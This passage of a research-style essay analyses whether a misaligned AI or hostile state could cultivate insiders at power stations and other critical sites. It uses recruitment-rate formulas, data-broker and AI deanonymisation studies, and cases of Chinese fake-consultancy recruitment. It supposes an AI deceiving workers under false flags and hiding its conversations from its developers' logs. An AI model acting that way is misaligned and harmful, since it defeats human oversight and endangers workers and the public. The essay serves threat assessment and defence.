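| 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63 per cent | Almost certain |
| 50 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 50 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 64 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 50 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.25 per cent | 39 per cent |

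To do as well with 50 operators as with 20,000 strangers, the recruiter would have to raise his success rate 400-fold, to 1 in 50. Lowering the cost of conversation lets him approach more people, but it doesn't by itself raise his success rate, and here there are only 50 people to approach.

The reporting rate in most of these rows is probably too low. One in 1,000 might be about right for strangers who mostly ignore a friendly message. It seems low for operators who have been explicitly asked to damage something, since both the Tesla employee and Joe Tidy of the BBC told their employers about much less alarming offers. If each of the 50 operators had a 1 in 10 chance of reporting the recruiter, he would almost certainly be reported at least once.

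He could try each operator several times, using a different persona each time, and AI would make this cheap. Ten attempts on each of the 50 would make 500 approaches and, by the formula, give a 2.5 per cent chance of a recruit and a 39 per cent chance of a report. But the formula assumes that each approach is independent of the others. If an operator refuses because of his character, later attempts will do no better than the first. Repeated attempts would help more if people's willingness depended on their circumstances, such as a new debt or a divorce. Either way, an operator who acquired ten new online friends in a year might become suspicious.

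Approaches made by one AI system are also less independent than the formula assumes. If the AI makes a mistake about switchgear that any operator would notice, all 50 conversations may fail for the same reason. For a given average success rate, shared failures make it less likely that at least one approach succeeds.

### When any recruit will do

Scale does help in some cases, such as Iran's recruitment campaign in Israel. In ynet's *Small jobs, quick cash*, the reporter Gilad Cohen says Iranian recruiters work "not with a fishing rod but with a net". He thinks their broader aim is to create chaos in Israeli society. Almost anybody can contribute to that by hanging a poster or burning a car, so the recruiters lose little when a particular person ignores them.

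The Stasi recruited on an even larger scale. Its Main Department I had about one informant for every 13 of the nearly 300,000 soldiers and civilian employees it was responsible for. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, informants in general mostly cooperated out of conviction, and seldom for money or because of blackmail. A foreign recruiter could not rely on that conviction. The Stasi was also asking for reports on colleagues, and people may be much more willing to give those than to damage equipment.

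The most worrying case for critical infrastructure is one where the recruiter does not need a particular power station. If any of 400 similar sites would do, and each has 50 people with the necessary access, he again has 20,000 people to approach and a 63 per cent chance of a recruit. This might apply to someone who wanted to frighten a country by contaminating the water in any town, but it would not apply to someone who wanted to black out a capital city at a chosen hour.

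Small sites make up much of this larger pool, which limits the damage from one success, but they may also have fewer staff on each shift and less money for security. A single site can therefore be fairly safe from this kind of recruitment while the sector as a whole is not.

### Whether anyone connects the reports

With the invented rates, the recruiter gets 20 reports for every recruit, however many people he approaches. How many he can recruit therefore depends on how many reports it takes to stop him.

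A small change to the earlier formula for getting an acceptance before a report allows for reports that lead nowhere. Let c be the chance that any one report leads the authorities to shut down the whole campaign, p the chance that a person does the act and r the chance that he reports. If the recruiter approaches people one after another and never runs out of them, his chance of getting a recruit before a shutdown is

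p / (p + cr).

If the first report always ended the campaign, c would be 1 and his chance would be just under 5 per cent, even if he could approach everyone in the world. If only 1 report in 20 led to a shutdown, his chance would be 50 per cent, and at 1 in 100 it would be 83 per cent. An AI that held all its conversations at once could do somewhat better, because a recruit might act before the authorities understood the first report.

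The reports could easily remain unconnected. Twenty reports spread over 400 sites would leave at least 380 sites with none. Each report might describe a pushy stranger with a different name and job, and each security office might reasonably close the case. Only someone who collected reports from across the sector would see a campaign. In Israel, a single security service is looking for Iranian recruiters and the public knows about them, yet police told ynet that the recruiting had not stopped. It continues because the authorities can catch recruits without reaching the handlers, who can open new accounts.

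The 50 operators at one power station are much better protected, because they share a security office and a single report can alert them all. An operator who had been enjoying a new friendship might then recognise it as a recruitment attempt.

When one system runs many accounts, finding one can also expose the others, because they may share a payment method, keep the same hours, repeat a turn of phrase or tell slightly different versions of one life story. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that the company banned the ChatGPT accounts of a scam network that may have been in touch with hundreds of targets, and gave other companies and the authorities information that could identify the network. After the Associated Press gave OpenAI evidence from its investigation of scam compounds, the company found and banned three more accounts.

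Bulk removals can be much larger. The Associated Press reported that in four days in May 2026, an American task force working with Meta, SpaceX, Google and others disrupted more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts in an operation against scam networks in Southeast Asia. This is good evidence that companies can find linked accounts when they cooperate, but the scammers had already opened or bought accounts on that scale. A recruiter with 1,000 profiles would be much harder to notice among them.

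A careful recruiter could also hide his conversations from AI companies such as OpenAI by running an openly available model on his own computers. Only the messaging and networking services could then link his profiles to each other, and on an encrypted app they would have to do so without reading the messages. By contrast, if a misaligned AI approached staff from inside its own company, the company could keep a full log of everything it wrote.

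### What an AI could learn from many failures

Scale could also raise the success rate itself. A human recruiter learns from perhaps a few dozen relationships in a career, and much of what he learns is lost when he retires. An AI system could compare thousands of conversations, keep what worked and use it with every target the next day. Scam syndicates already collect some of the necessary records. C4ADS (2026) found that the 007TG software analysed emotional shifts in targets' replies, although probably to check whether scam workers were meeting their quotas.

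If such learning worked, the recruiter could practise on people he didn't need and approach the 50 operators last. This is the best objection to the table above, because practice would raise the success rate that matters for a small group.

A recruiter learns slowly when successes are rare. Suppose one method of approach would succeed with 1 person in 20,000 and another with 1 in 10,000. After trying each on 20,000 people, he should expect one success with the worse method and two with the better, a difference that chance could easily produce or reverse. To get fairly clear evidence, he would need to try each method on about 200,000 people, enough to expect ten successes with one and twenty with the other. Along the way he could expect about 400 reports.

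An AI would get much more feedback on the earlier steps, such as whether people answer, confide in it or do it a small favour, because thousands of people would do these things. It could therefore improve quickly at those steps, but it is uncertain whether that would also make people more willing to cause harm. A system that learned only from friendly replies might befriend 50 operators who would still refuse to sabotage their equipment.

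## Can vulnerable critical workers be found from leaked and purchased data?

A recruiter who knew in advance which operators might give in would not have to befriend them all. When spotting and assessing recruits, case officers look for people with access and a reason to say yes, such as debt, loneliness, illness or resentment. They used to learn much of this in person, but some of it is now in databases that criminals steal and companies sell.

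| Kind of record | What it can reveal about access | What it can reveal about weaknesses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional profiles | Employer and job title | Little, apart from a lost job or a stalled career | People exaggerate and leave things out |
| Stolen personnel files | Post and history of employment | Debts, health, family | They go out of date |
| Data-broker lists | Occupation, sometimes employer | Credit rating, health, interest in gambling | Some entries are guesses |
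| Phone-location data | Where somebody works, and when | Visits they might want to hide | They usually carry no name |

### The American background files

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept files on people the government had investigated before trusting them with sensitive work. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that hackers copied these files in July and August 2014. They took 4.2 million personnel records that December and 5.6 million fingerprints the following March. CBS News reports that many people blamed the Chinese government.

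The files stolen in the OPM breach covered 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million other people, according to Computer Weekly's *Basic security could have prevented OPM breach says report*. Dark Reading's *OPM Breach Two Waves of Attacks Likely Connected, Congressional Probe Concludes* says they included family, health and financial histories. These facts would be very useful to a recruiter, because the government collects them partly to judge whether somebody could put pressure on the applicant. FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016) quotes a congressional committee's view that the files' intelligence value "cannot be overstated, nor will it ever be fully known".

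The second half of that judgement is easier to accept than the first. There seems to be no public case of a foreign service using the files to find a recruit, although a service would have good reason to hide one. The files are also more than a decade old, so many of the debts in them have been paid and many of the people have retired. They cover people who sought federal work or clearances, which most control-room operators and bank officers never did.

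### What Duke's researchers bought

Data brokers collect information about people, infer more, and sell the result. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023) at Duke University examined how easily a foreign government could buy such data on American troops. They contacted 12 American brokers and bought eight datasets from three of them.

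The researchers paid about $10,300 for nearly 50,000 records, at 12 to 32 cents a person. Each record had a name and contact details. One set, covering active-duty troops in and around Washington, included income, net worth, credit rating, religion and whether there were children at home. Another recorded 15 health conditions for 15,000 people, and a third included people's interest in gambling.

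Five of the 12 brokers checked nothing beyond the payment details. One wanted to verify the team's identity but dropped this when the researchers agreed to pay by bank transfer. Two others objected that the team had no website or was not a verified company, and a location-data broker said it did not sell data around sensitive sites such as military bases. The researchers then approached the three sellers again from an Asian web address with a server in Singapore. All three sold them data, though one withheld financial details. Another supplied credit ratings and net worth for people around Fort Bragg and Quantico, two large military sites.

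The brokers may have cared more about who was buying than these purchases suggest, since the invoices carried the address of Duke's public policy school. A foreign intelligence service would have had to invent a similar affiliation, but it could easily do that.

It is less certain that the records were accurate. One broker promised at least 90 per cent accuracy but seemed to verify only the email addresses. An "interest in gambling" might mean heavy losses, a single trip to Las Vegas or a mistaken inference. Soldiers are also an established marketing category, with lists such as "Military Families Mailing List" on sale, and the Duke team did not try to buy a list of power-station staff. But CSIS's *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation* notes that brokers' data inevitably include leading engineers and employees of defence companies. Jacobs's *The ad-tracking industry is exposing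 US soldiers on the battlefield* reports that investigators also found advertising categories for workers at firms licensed to build missiles and cryptographic systems. Brokers could plausibly offer a similar list of utility workers.

### Phones that go to work

Many apps send a phone's location to advertising companies, and brokers resell it. In *Anyone Can Buy Data Tracking U.S. Soldiers and Spies*, Cameron and Mehrotra (2024) worked with two German news organisations to analyse billions of location coordinates. They followed the phones of American personnel in Germany to their homes, their children's schools and brothels. Lawfare reports that up to 189 devices had sent 38,474 signals from inside Büchel Air Base, where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons.

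The data came without names, but the reporters identified an official at a field office of Germany's foreign intelligence service from where a phone was at night and during the day, according to The Record. Location data therefore show a recruiter who regularly enters a restricted building, even if that person has never mentioned the job online, and may also reveal something the person would rather keep private.

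Hostile forces already seem to use such data for other purposes. According to *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026), military officials have received reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target American troops in war zones. Lawmakers have warned that the data could also help foreign intelligence services, but a warning is weaker evidence than a documented case.

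### What AI adds

Until recently, people had to do the tedious work of matching a phone's location trace or an anonymous post to a person. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) tested whether AI agents could do it. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and generated three weeks of artificial location traces around each volunteer's real home and workplace. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched public sources for the person behind each trace.

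The agents named 19 of the 43 people, 18 of them correctly. The researchers judged that only 25 of the 43 could be identified from public sources, so the agents found 72 per cent of those. An attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes without supervision. A 2007 study used an online directory to name about 5 per cent of drivers from their location traces. The new figures come from a small sample in one country with unusually useful public registers, and the artificial traces may have been cleaner than those that brokers sell.

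Linking a named worker to an anonymous account might be more useful to a recruiter. A forum account under another name might reveal that an operator drinks or hates his manager, which his professional profile won't mention. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed the obvious identifiers and had language models look for each person among about 89,000 accounts. When set so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, the system found 45 per cent of the people. An older matching method found 0.1 per cent.

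These people had all linked the two accounts publicly, so they had probably been less careful than someone with a secret. The researchers did much worse with people who had revealed little. They split Reddit users' film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them. They found 48 per cent of users who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both profiles, but only 3 per cent of those with a single film in common. In this test, 90 per cent of the matches they proposed were correct. An operator who complained about his job twice under a false name would be hard to find.

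*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on 822 invented interviews based on real people. The best five configurations, two of which used openly available models, identified the person in 47 to 48 per cent of cases. For the six strongest systems with web search, 89 to 97 per cent of high-confidence claims were correct. But the real people had all introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, often linking to their own websites, and most shift workers have a much smaller online presence.

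AI can also infer personal traits from posts without knowing who wrote them. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), a system built on GPT-4 did this with Reddit users' posts. Its accuracy rose from 85 per cent for its least confident inferences to 100 per cent for its most confident. Accuracy was measured against human judgement, though, so a user who lied convincingly could have misled both the system and the human judges.

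A recruiter might not need leaked or purchased data to learn about a worker's troubles, since people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues confided even in a cold chatbot. Purchased data may be most useful for revealing who has access, which a stranger can't easily ask about. An AI system already working inside a company might have information on workers' access and their troubles.

### From a list to a recruit

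The AI systems are good at identifying people partly because they can check an identity against other evidence, such as a staff page or a public register. No such record shows who would sabotage a substation if a friend asked them to, so a recruiter has to guess from debts, illness and resentment, which are common among people who never betray anyone.

The OPM files and Herbig's study of American spies give a rough idea of how rarely people with serious debts or grievances become spies. If one in ten of the 19.7 million applicants in the files had such a problem (an invented share), that would be nearly two million people. Even if all 209 of Herbig's offenders, from almost seventy years, were among them, along with a hundred uncaught spies for each one caught, about 99 in 100 of these people would never have spied.

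Skilled recruiters never approached most of the two million, so the share who would have agreed if asked could be higher than the share who spied. But it would have to be enormously higher before debt alone became a good reason to expect someone to agree.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula that shows how rarity spoils a prediction. Adapted to recruiting, let π be the share of workers who would do the harmful act, T the chance that a system flags such a worker, and F the chance that it flags one who would refuse. The share of flagged workers who would really do it is

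πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 workers with the right access could be turned, and that a system flags 80 per cent of those 10 and 5 per cent of the rest. These figures are invented, and the assumed accuracy is generous. The system would flag about 508 people, of whom 8 could be turned. The other 500 would be honest people with money troubles or a bad boss. An employer who used the same system to look for future traitors would have to suspect all 508.

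False leads are less of a problem for the recruiter. If 1 worker in 100 reports an approach, approaching all 10,000 would bring him ten recruits and about 100 reports. Approaching only the 508 on the list would bring eight recruits and about five reports. So even if more than 98 per cent of the names on it are false leads, the list could make a large campaign much safer to run. It would help him far less against the 50 operators of one power station, since none of them may be recruitable.

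However, he would probably not get a system this good. Training one would take many examples of people who had agreed to sabotage their workplace and of people who had refused, and hardly any such records exist. If a weaker system flagged half of the willing workers and a quarter of the others, 1 in 500 of those flagged would do it, only twice the rate from picking names at random.

Accuracy is also hard to prove when matches are rare, even for identification. Lermen and colleagues report that when only one person in 10,000 had a match, one of their systems could still find about 9 per cent of those matches, with 90 per cent of its answers correct. That requires the system to wrongly name an account for no more than about one in a million of the people without a match. The researchers tested 5,000 such people, so their estimate depends on having seen no errors among them. If the true error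 rate were 1 in 5,000, only about 4 per cent of the answers would be correct.

### Making workers harder to find

Since the Duke study, the United States has restricted or banned bulk transfers of such sensitive data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to people and companies closely tied to them. The Justice Department began enforcing the rule on 9 July 2025, according to Proskauer's *DOJ Begins Enforcement of New Data Security Program*, and all of it has been in effect since that October, according to White & Case (2026). The rule covers location, financial, health and other data, even if the seller has removed the names. It also applies to information linked to government personnel, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Enforcement Under the National Security Division's Data Security Program*.

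Companies that break the rule risk civil and criminal penalties. No penalty seems to have been widely reported, which could mean that companies are complying, investigations are slow or enforcement is weak. The rule would make an open purchase by a Chinese company much harder. It would do less to stop a buyer who hid behind a company in Singapore, as a spy could, and it is not aimed at criminals inside the United States. A short list of staff at a private power company might also fall outside the rule, because it is neither bulk data nor data about government personnel.

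The American armed forces have switched off advertising identifiers on many military phones and computers to limit what data brokers can collect, according to Daily Sabah's *US military disables advertising IDs amid troop tracking concerns*. These identifiers let companies follow a device from app to app. But TechRadar's *US military troops can still be hit by targeted attacks* reports that older data remain on sale and that personal phones may still be supplying more. Utility workers also carry personal phones, and their employers have less power to control the settings.

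Publishing less about who does what should help, since the people easiest to identify in these experiments had left the most public traces. In the Swiss test, the agents did better with people listed in a public residential register. Removing names alone helps much less. When Wen and Li masked names and similar details in a sample of interviews that AI had been able to identify, at least one system still identified 85 per cent of them. A utility could leave shift staff off its website and ask them not to name particular control systems in their profiles, though engineers need some of that detail to find another job.

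Employers can't take back stolen data, but they can tell workers how a thief might use it. Breach notices tend to concentrate on identity theft, and the American government arranged credit monitoring after the OPM breach. That helps if someone opens a bank account in a worker's name, but it doesn't prepare the worker for a sympathetic stranger who claims to have been through a similar divorce. A notice could warn workers that someone may use their personal details to befriend them, perhaps years later, and tell them whom to call.

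## Does it matter that the recruit does not know who is asking?

Many people who would do a favour for a consultant or a fellow protester would refuse to help a hostile state, and hardly anyone would knowingly help an AI system that had escaped its developers' control. Recruiters can avoid that refusal by hiding or lying about whom the recruit will serve, which intelligence officers call recruiting under a false flag.

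East Germany hid its role from the NATO interpreter who gave in only to her fourth Romeo, a man posing as a Danish intelligence officer. Denmark belonged to NATO, so she could tell herself that the secrets were staying among allies. Her later guilt suggests that the lie made spying easier to excuse but did not make it seem innocent. The East Germans also had to keep the lie going, which is why the false priest they sent to her spoke Danish. Perhaps the fourth man would have succeeded whatever country he claimed to serve, because she liked him better than the others, but the service evidently thought the Danish story was worth protecting.

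In Martin and Mercer's terms she was a witting insider, because she knew the act was illicit. She was wrong only about whom it helped. Other false flags also hide that anything improper is going on. A retired official paid to write a report on trade policy may think of it as ordinary freelance work.

### Protesters who were Iranian operatives

Ynet's *Israelis face espionage charges of spying for Iran, in court indictment* describes a false flag that did not last. Prosecutors say that in May 2025 Yoni Segal, 18, and Nehorai Mizrahi, 20, both from Tiberias, made contact on Telegram with Iranian operatives posing as left-wing, anti-government protesters. (They are probably the two young men who, according to All Israel News, agreed to train abroad for an assassination.) For their first tasks, they wrote notes with a slogan calling the prime minister a dictator, burned them and sent proof. The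 operatives paid them in cryptocurrency.

A protest group might want that. It would have much less reason to want the next job, which was recording the security cameras, guards and entrances at a Tel Aviv hospital and watching shopping malls in three cities. The operatives then offered each man 200,000 shekels, about $54,000, to travel to Iran for assassination training. Both allegedly agreed, though the trip never took place. According to the indictment, they had recognised their contacts as Iranian agents and carried on anyway.

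If the prosecutors are right, the disguise helped at most with the early tasks, and after that the money was enough. Segal's lawyer denies all the charges. The disguise may not have been necessary even at the start, since Iranian recruiters have also openly invited Israelis to work for Iranian intelligence. Court cases over-represent recruits who carried on after realising who was paying them, because those who quit at that point would have done less for prosecutors to charge.

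### How a fake consultancy recruits

Chinese intelligence seems to use a more durable disguise. In June 2026 the domestic intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint bulletin about it, which they called unprecedented, according to Bloomberg's *US, 'Five Eyes' Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026). The bulletin, which the Government of Canada published as *Safeguarding our secrets*, describes how officers of China's military intelligence services, or people working for them, pose as employees of private consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms based outside China.

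The recruiters advertise for foreign policy or defence analysts on LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. Applicants send résumés, and the recruiters rank them by how likely each person is to have access to sensitive information. They don't need to buy data about potential recruits, because the applicants supply it themselves.

Any interview takes place online. The interviewer may ask about contacts in government, or ask members of the armed forces about their unit, base or ship. The candidate then writes a trial report on a subject that can be researched entirely from public sources, such as trade or China's relations with another country.

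After that, the recruiter says the client needs more privileged information for further reports. At some point the conversation moves to an encrypted messaging app, which the recruiter presents as more secure. Pay ranges from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, with higher offers for more sensitive material. The money often comes from the account of someone the recruit has never met.

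Until the recruiter asks for privileged information, all this looks like legitimate consulting, since genuine consultancies also withhold their clients' names and pay well for expertise. The trial report serves a similar purpose to the office telephone directory in Burkett's account of recruitment, but it is safer for the recruiter because the candidate breaks no rule by writing it. By the time the recruiter asks for something improper, the candidate has already worked for the firm and taken its money.

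Even the innocent reports can be useful to recruiters. The agencies warn that recruiters can combine unclassified information with more sensitive material to build a fuller picture, so a recruit might do some harm without doing anything he would recognise as wrong.

Canada's own advice, published with the bulletin, adds that recruiters may hide their affiliation to preserve the target's "plausible deniability". The disguise can therefore be useful to both sides even when it no longer fools the recruit. A recruit who suspects the truth can avoid asking and go on thinking of himself as a consultant.

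Not knowing who is asking may not protect a recruit in court. Information Age's *Chinese spies use LinkedIn to target Australian officials* describes Alexander Csergo, an Australian businessman in Shanghai whom a supposed consulting firm approached in late 2021. He met two people and wrote them reports for cash. An Australian court sentenced him to more than three years in prison for reckless foreign interference. Prosecutors argued that he had been reckless about whether he was supporting a foreign power's intelligence work, so they did not have to show that he knew.

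### How many people they have approached

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said in 2023 that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain, some of them through LinkedIn (City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk*). IBTimes UK's *Inside the 'Honeypot' Traps* puts the number at more than 200,000, but it cites the Daily Star, a tabloid, and no MI5 document. The larger number is probably a mistake, perhaps an extra zero. In 2022 the British government said that fake profiles of all kinds had targeted over 10,000 people in a year (UK government's *New app to counter malicious approaches online*), and at that rate it would take about twenty years to reach 200,000.

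Other countries have published smaller counts. Germany reported at least 10,000 targets in 2017 and France more than 4,000 in 2019, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2025). All these figures count approaches, and the agencies have not said how many people replied or handed anything over.

In November 2025 MI5 warned members of Parliament and their staff about two LinkedIn profiles. The Speaker of the House of Commons told members that the recruiters wanted to collect information and "lay the groundwork for long-term relationships" (Hui, 2025, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*). MI5 also said thousands of suspicious job adverts had appeared on recruitment sites, according to Arab News' *Britain’s MI5 spy service warns lawmakers of Chinese spy risk* (2025).

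Mass dismissals from the American government that year gave recruiters more people in need of work to target. Max Lesser, an analyst at FDD, found a group of linked consultancies and headhunting firms advertising for former officials. One advert showed more than 200 applications, according to Reuters' *Shadowy China network trying to lure fired US govt workers, shows research*. Reuters found fake addresses and dead phone lines, but could not establish that the Chinese government was involved or that anyone had been recruited. The next month, the American government's counterintelligence centre said that foreign services, particularly China's, were posing as consultancies and headhunting firms to recruit current and former officials, according to The Washington Times (2025).

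The FBI seized 13 websites of this kind in June 2026. According to the Justice Department, the people behind them used AI-generated photographs and stolen identities, and had recruits sign contracts and confidentiality agreements. They deny that any foreign government was involved. Some of the work was careless. One firm's supposed staff shared their names with characters in the comedy film *Anchorman* (FDD, *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy*, 2026). A month after the seizures, suspicious consultancies were still looking for people with military and government experience (FDD, *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience*, 2026).

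China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in London called the November 2025 warning "pure fabrication and malicious slander". After the Five Eyes bulletin, an embassy spokesperson said the alliance's own members spy around the world, according to The Indian Express' *Linkedin, Upwork among websites used by Chinese spies to target government officials*. The agencies have published little of the evidence behind their counts, so outsiders have to take the numbers largely on trust. The evidence for the method is stronger, because courts have convicted people for their part in it.

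### What two convictions reveal

Kevin Mallory had worked for the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency before becoming a consultant. By early 2017 his business was failing and he was in danger of losing his $900,000 house. That February a recruiter wrote to him on LinkedIn on behalf of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, a think tank that prosecutors regard as a cover for Chinese espionage (NDTV's *Kevin Mallory was convicted of conspiring to sell secrets*).

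He travelled to Shanghai in March and April and sold classified defence information for $25,000, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2019). The US Justice Department found that he had sent at least two documents through a covert communications device. One document on the device identified people who had secretly helped the United States. He claimed that he had been running his own sting to expose Chinese methods, but the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

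Mallory did not stay deceived for long, if he ever was. On 5 May, about three months after the first contact, he wrote to the Chinese officer, "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid." The think tank gave him a respectable reason to reply and to travel. He also met his contacts in person, so his case is weak evidence that a recruiter could get the same documents entirely online.

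Chinese intelligence recruited Dickson Yeo in 2015, when he was a doctoral student from Singapore giving a presentation in Beijing. In 2018 he set up a fake consulting company whose adverts drew more than 400 applications, and he recruited three American government workers, according to IntelliBriefs' *LinkedIn spy scandal shines spotlight on China’s online espionage* (2020). NDTV's *Chinese Spies Using Fake Jobs On LinkedIn To Get US Government Information* reports that about 90 per cent of the résumés came from military and government employees with security clearances. Yeo pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of a foreign power (Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*).

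If all three recruits were among the applicants, which is not certain, Yeo won over fewer than 1 in 130 of them. That rate is far higher than the 1 in 20,000 assumed earlier for getting a cultivated stranger to commit sabotage. But these people had applied for a job, and Yeo was collecting information rather than asking them to break anything.

Recruiters pay little for such information. LB.ua's *викрили мережу що за допомогою фальшивих вакансій виманювала держтаємниці у чиновників США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a CNN investigation, describes Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon employee who received $1,200 from a supposed Malaysian think tank for a report based only on public sources. Former colleagues later told him that the organisation did not exist and that its representative had been in touch with others at the Pentagon.

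### If the recruiter is software

Some people knowingly spy for a foreign state because they sympathise with it, as Ana Montes did for Cuba. A misaligned AI might have a few sympathisers too, such as the sincere advocates Dassanayake and colleagues imagine, but they would be more likely to help it get free than to help it damage a power grid. It would need to recruit almost everyone else under a false flag. A worker would never have to learn that the friend or consultant is a program, or that its goal has nothing to do with the reasons it gives.

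Recruiters already use AI to build such disguises. A firm calling itself Nimbus Hub offered a staff member of an American congressional committee $10,000 for insights into policy on China, trade and Venezuela. According to FDD's *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026), OpenAI found that the people behind the firm used ChatGPT to prepare personalised, flattering messages. The staffer reported the offer to his supervisors, so the case does not show that AI makes recruiters more successful.

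An AI could use a different disguise with each of many workers at the same time. It would also have fewer accomplices who could expose it. Someone recruited under a false flag can tell the police only about the persona, but human intelligence services also employ people who know the truth. Gabriele Gast was caught because a senior East German officer gave her name to the West. An AI pursuing its own goal would have no colleagues who could do this, although an AI company's logs might reveal as much as a defector.

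The British government believes the two profiles in MI5's 2025 warning belong to genuine headhunters working for Chinese intelligence officials (UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK*). Real people can make a false flag much more convincing. An AI posing as an ordinary client might hire a recruitment firm, whose staff could meet candidates without knowing whom they were working for. This would partly solve the problem that software cannot meet anybody, but there seems to be no public case of it, and the headhunters could become suspicious too.

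### A request that is wrong whoever makes it

A false flag only removes objections to the sponsor. Let q be the share of workers who would carry out a request for some sponsor they found acceptable, and s the share of those who would still do it for the real sponsor. If the workers know who is asking, the share who agree is qs. If they believe a perfectly chosen false flag, the share is q. Such a flag multiplies the number of recruits by 1/s, but it cannot raise the share above q.

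The table applies this to 50 workers with the right access, using invented values.

| Request | q | s | At least one agrees, sponsor known | At least one agrees, false flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report on a public matter | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 64 per cent | Almost certain |
| Hand over a restricted document | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 | 2.5 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Damage equipment | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.25 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

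I have assumed that the sponsor matters less for sabotage.

The harm from a leaked document depends largely on who receives it, so people care a great deal about the recipient. A blackout does the same harm whoever ordered it, so someone willing to cause one probably cares less about who is asking.

A false flag can achieve a lot when the request seems harmless. An Australian trade official told a suspected Chinese account that his government job ruled out taking its money, but he volunteered to put the sender in touch with his professional contacts, according to Information Age. He would presumably not have made that offer to someone he knew to be a Chinese intelligence officer. An engineer at a utility might similarly describe its backup arrangements to a supposed researcher, but would be far less likely to disable them at the researcher's request.

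The low value of q for sabotage may be wrong for workers with strong political convictions. A technician who would never damage a pipeline for Russia might do it for a climate group he believed in, and for him s would be close to zero. Such people are probably rare among staff in critical jobs, but a false flag would make the most difference with them. An AI could claim to represent whichever cause each one supported.

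False flags also fail when somebody checks them. A "William Harrison" of a Singapore consultancy offered the reporters' organisation ICIJ $300 per article. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name (ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*). LB.ua describes a woman who claimed on a video call to be a Boston University researcher. The consultant she was talking to recorded the call and gave the recording to the FBI. The university had no record of her.

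AI can produce a convincing website or face, but it can't make a real university vouch for an invented employee. An online friend who claims no employer or institution gives a worker less to check. He also has less authority to explain why a valve should be open, unless he pretends to speak for the worker's own company. In that case, the worker may not realise that the act is sabotage.

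## Does trust turn into harmful acts at work?

Shan Hanes ran Heartland Tri-State Bank, a small lender in the farming town of Elkhart, Kansas. Between May and July 2023 he sent about $47.1 million of its money to people he had met online, and the bank failed. The case is a strong example for people who expect AI to cultivate insiders, because Hanes held a trusted position and did this after months of messages from strangers.

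### How a banker emptied his bank

Hanes knew about this kind of danger. As chair of the Kansas Bankers Association, he told an interviewer in 2022 that awareness of cryptocurrency was a top priority for his board, according to *Victim or Perpetrator?* (Engen, 2025). That December, a woman calling herself Bella approached him on social media and claimed that her aunt ran a cryptocurrency firm in Australia. They were soon messaging on WhatsApp, usually several times a day, according to *The Cryptocurrency Scam That Turned a Small Town Against Itself* (2025).

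He began with his own money. Stang's *Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), his lawyer's plea for a lighter sentence, lists at least $195,000 in lost savings, personal loans and money from his daughter's college fund. Banking Dive dates his first theft, $30,000 from his church, to January 2023, weeks after the first messages. By April he had taken $50,000 from the church and a local investment club.

Then he turned to the bank. NBC Miami's *Cryptocurrency ‘pig butchering’ scam wrecks Kansas bank* (2024), which draws on court filings, reports a first wire of $5,000 in May. Two weeks later Hanes sent $1.5 million, and the next day he sent the same amount again. Two later wires were for $10 million or more. Prosecutors said that each payment led to a demand for another, to guarantee or unfreeze the earlier ones. (Banking Dive's timeline has him embezzling from the bank by March, so the $5,000 may not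 have been his first theft there.)

Hanes needed his staff's help, and the fullest account of it is the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024). The wire requests named a cryptocurrency platform, which was odd for a bank that mostly lent to farmers. Six of the ten large wires exceeded the daily limit for one sender, which was $5 million until the board cut it to $3 million on 24 June. Employees processed them anyway. They followed the rule that two people must handle each wire, but they worked for Hanes, and he told them he was helping a client. The chief financial officer, who was also responsible for reporting suspicious transactions, approved eight wires. To fund the wires, the bank borrowed about $45 million, more than three times its capital.

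Hanes got his plainest warning from Brian Mitchell, a neighbour and client. On the morning of 5 July, Hanes asked Mitchell to lend him $12 million for ten days and offered him $1 million in return. Mitchell refused and told Hanes he was in a scam. That same day Hanes had his staff wire another $8 million, and two days later another $4.4 million.

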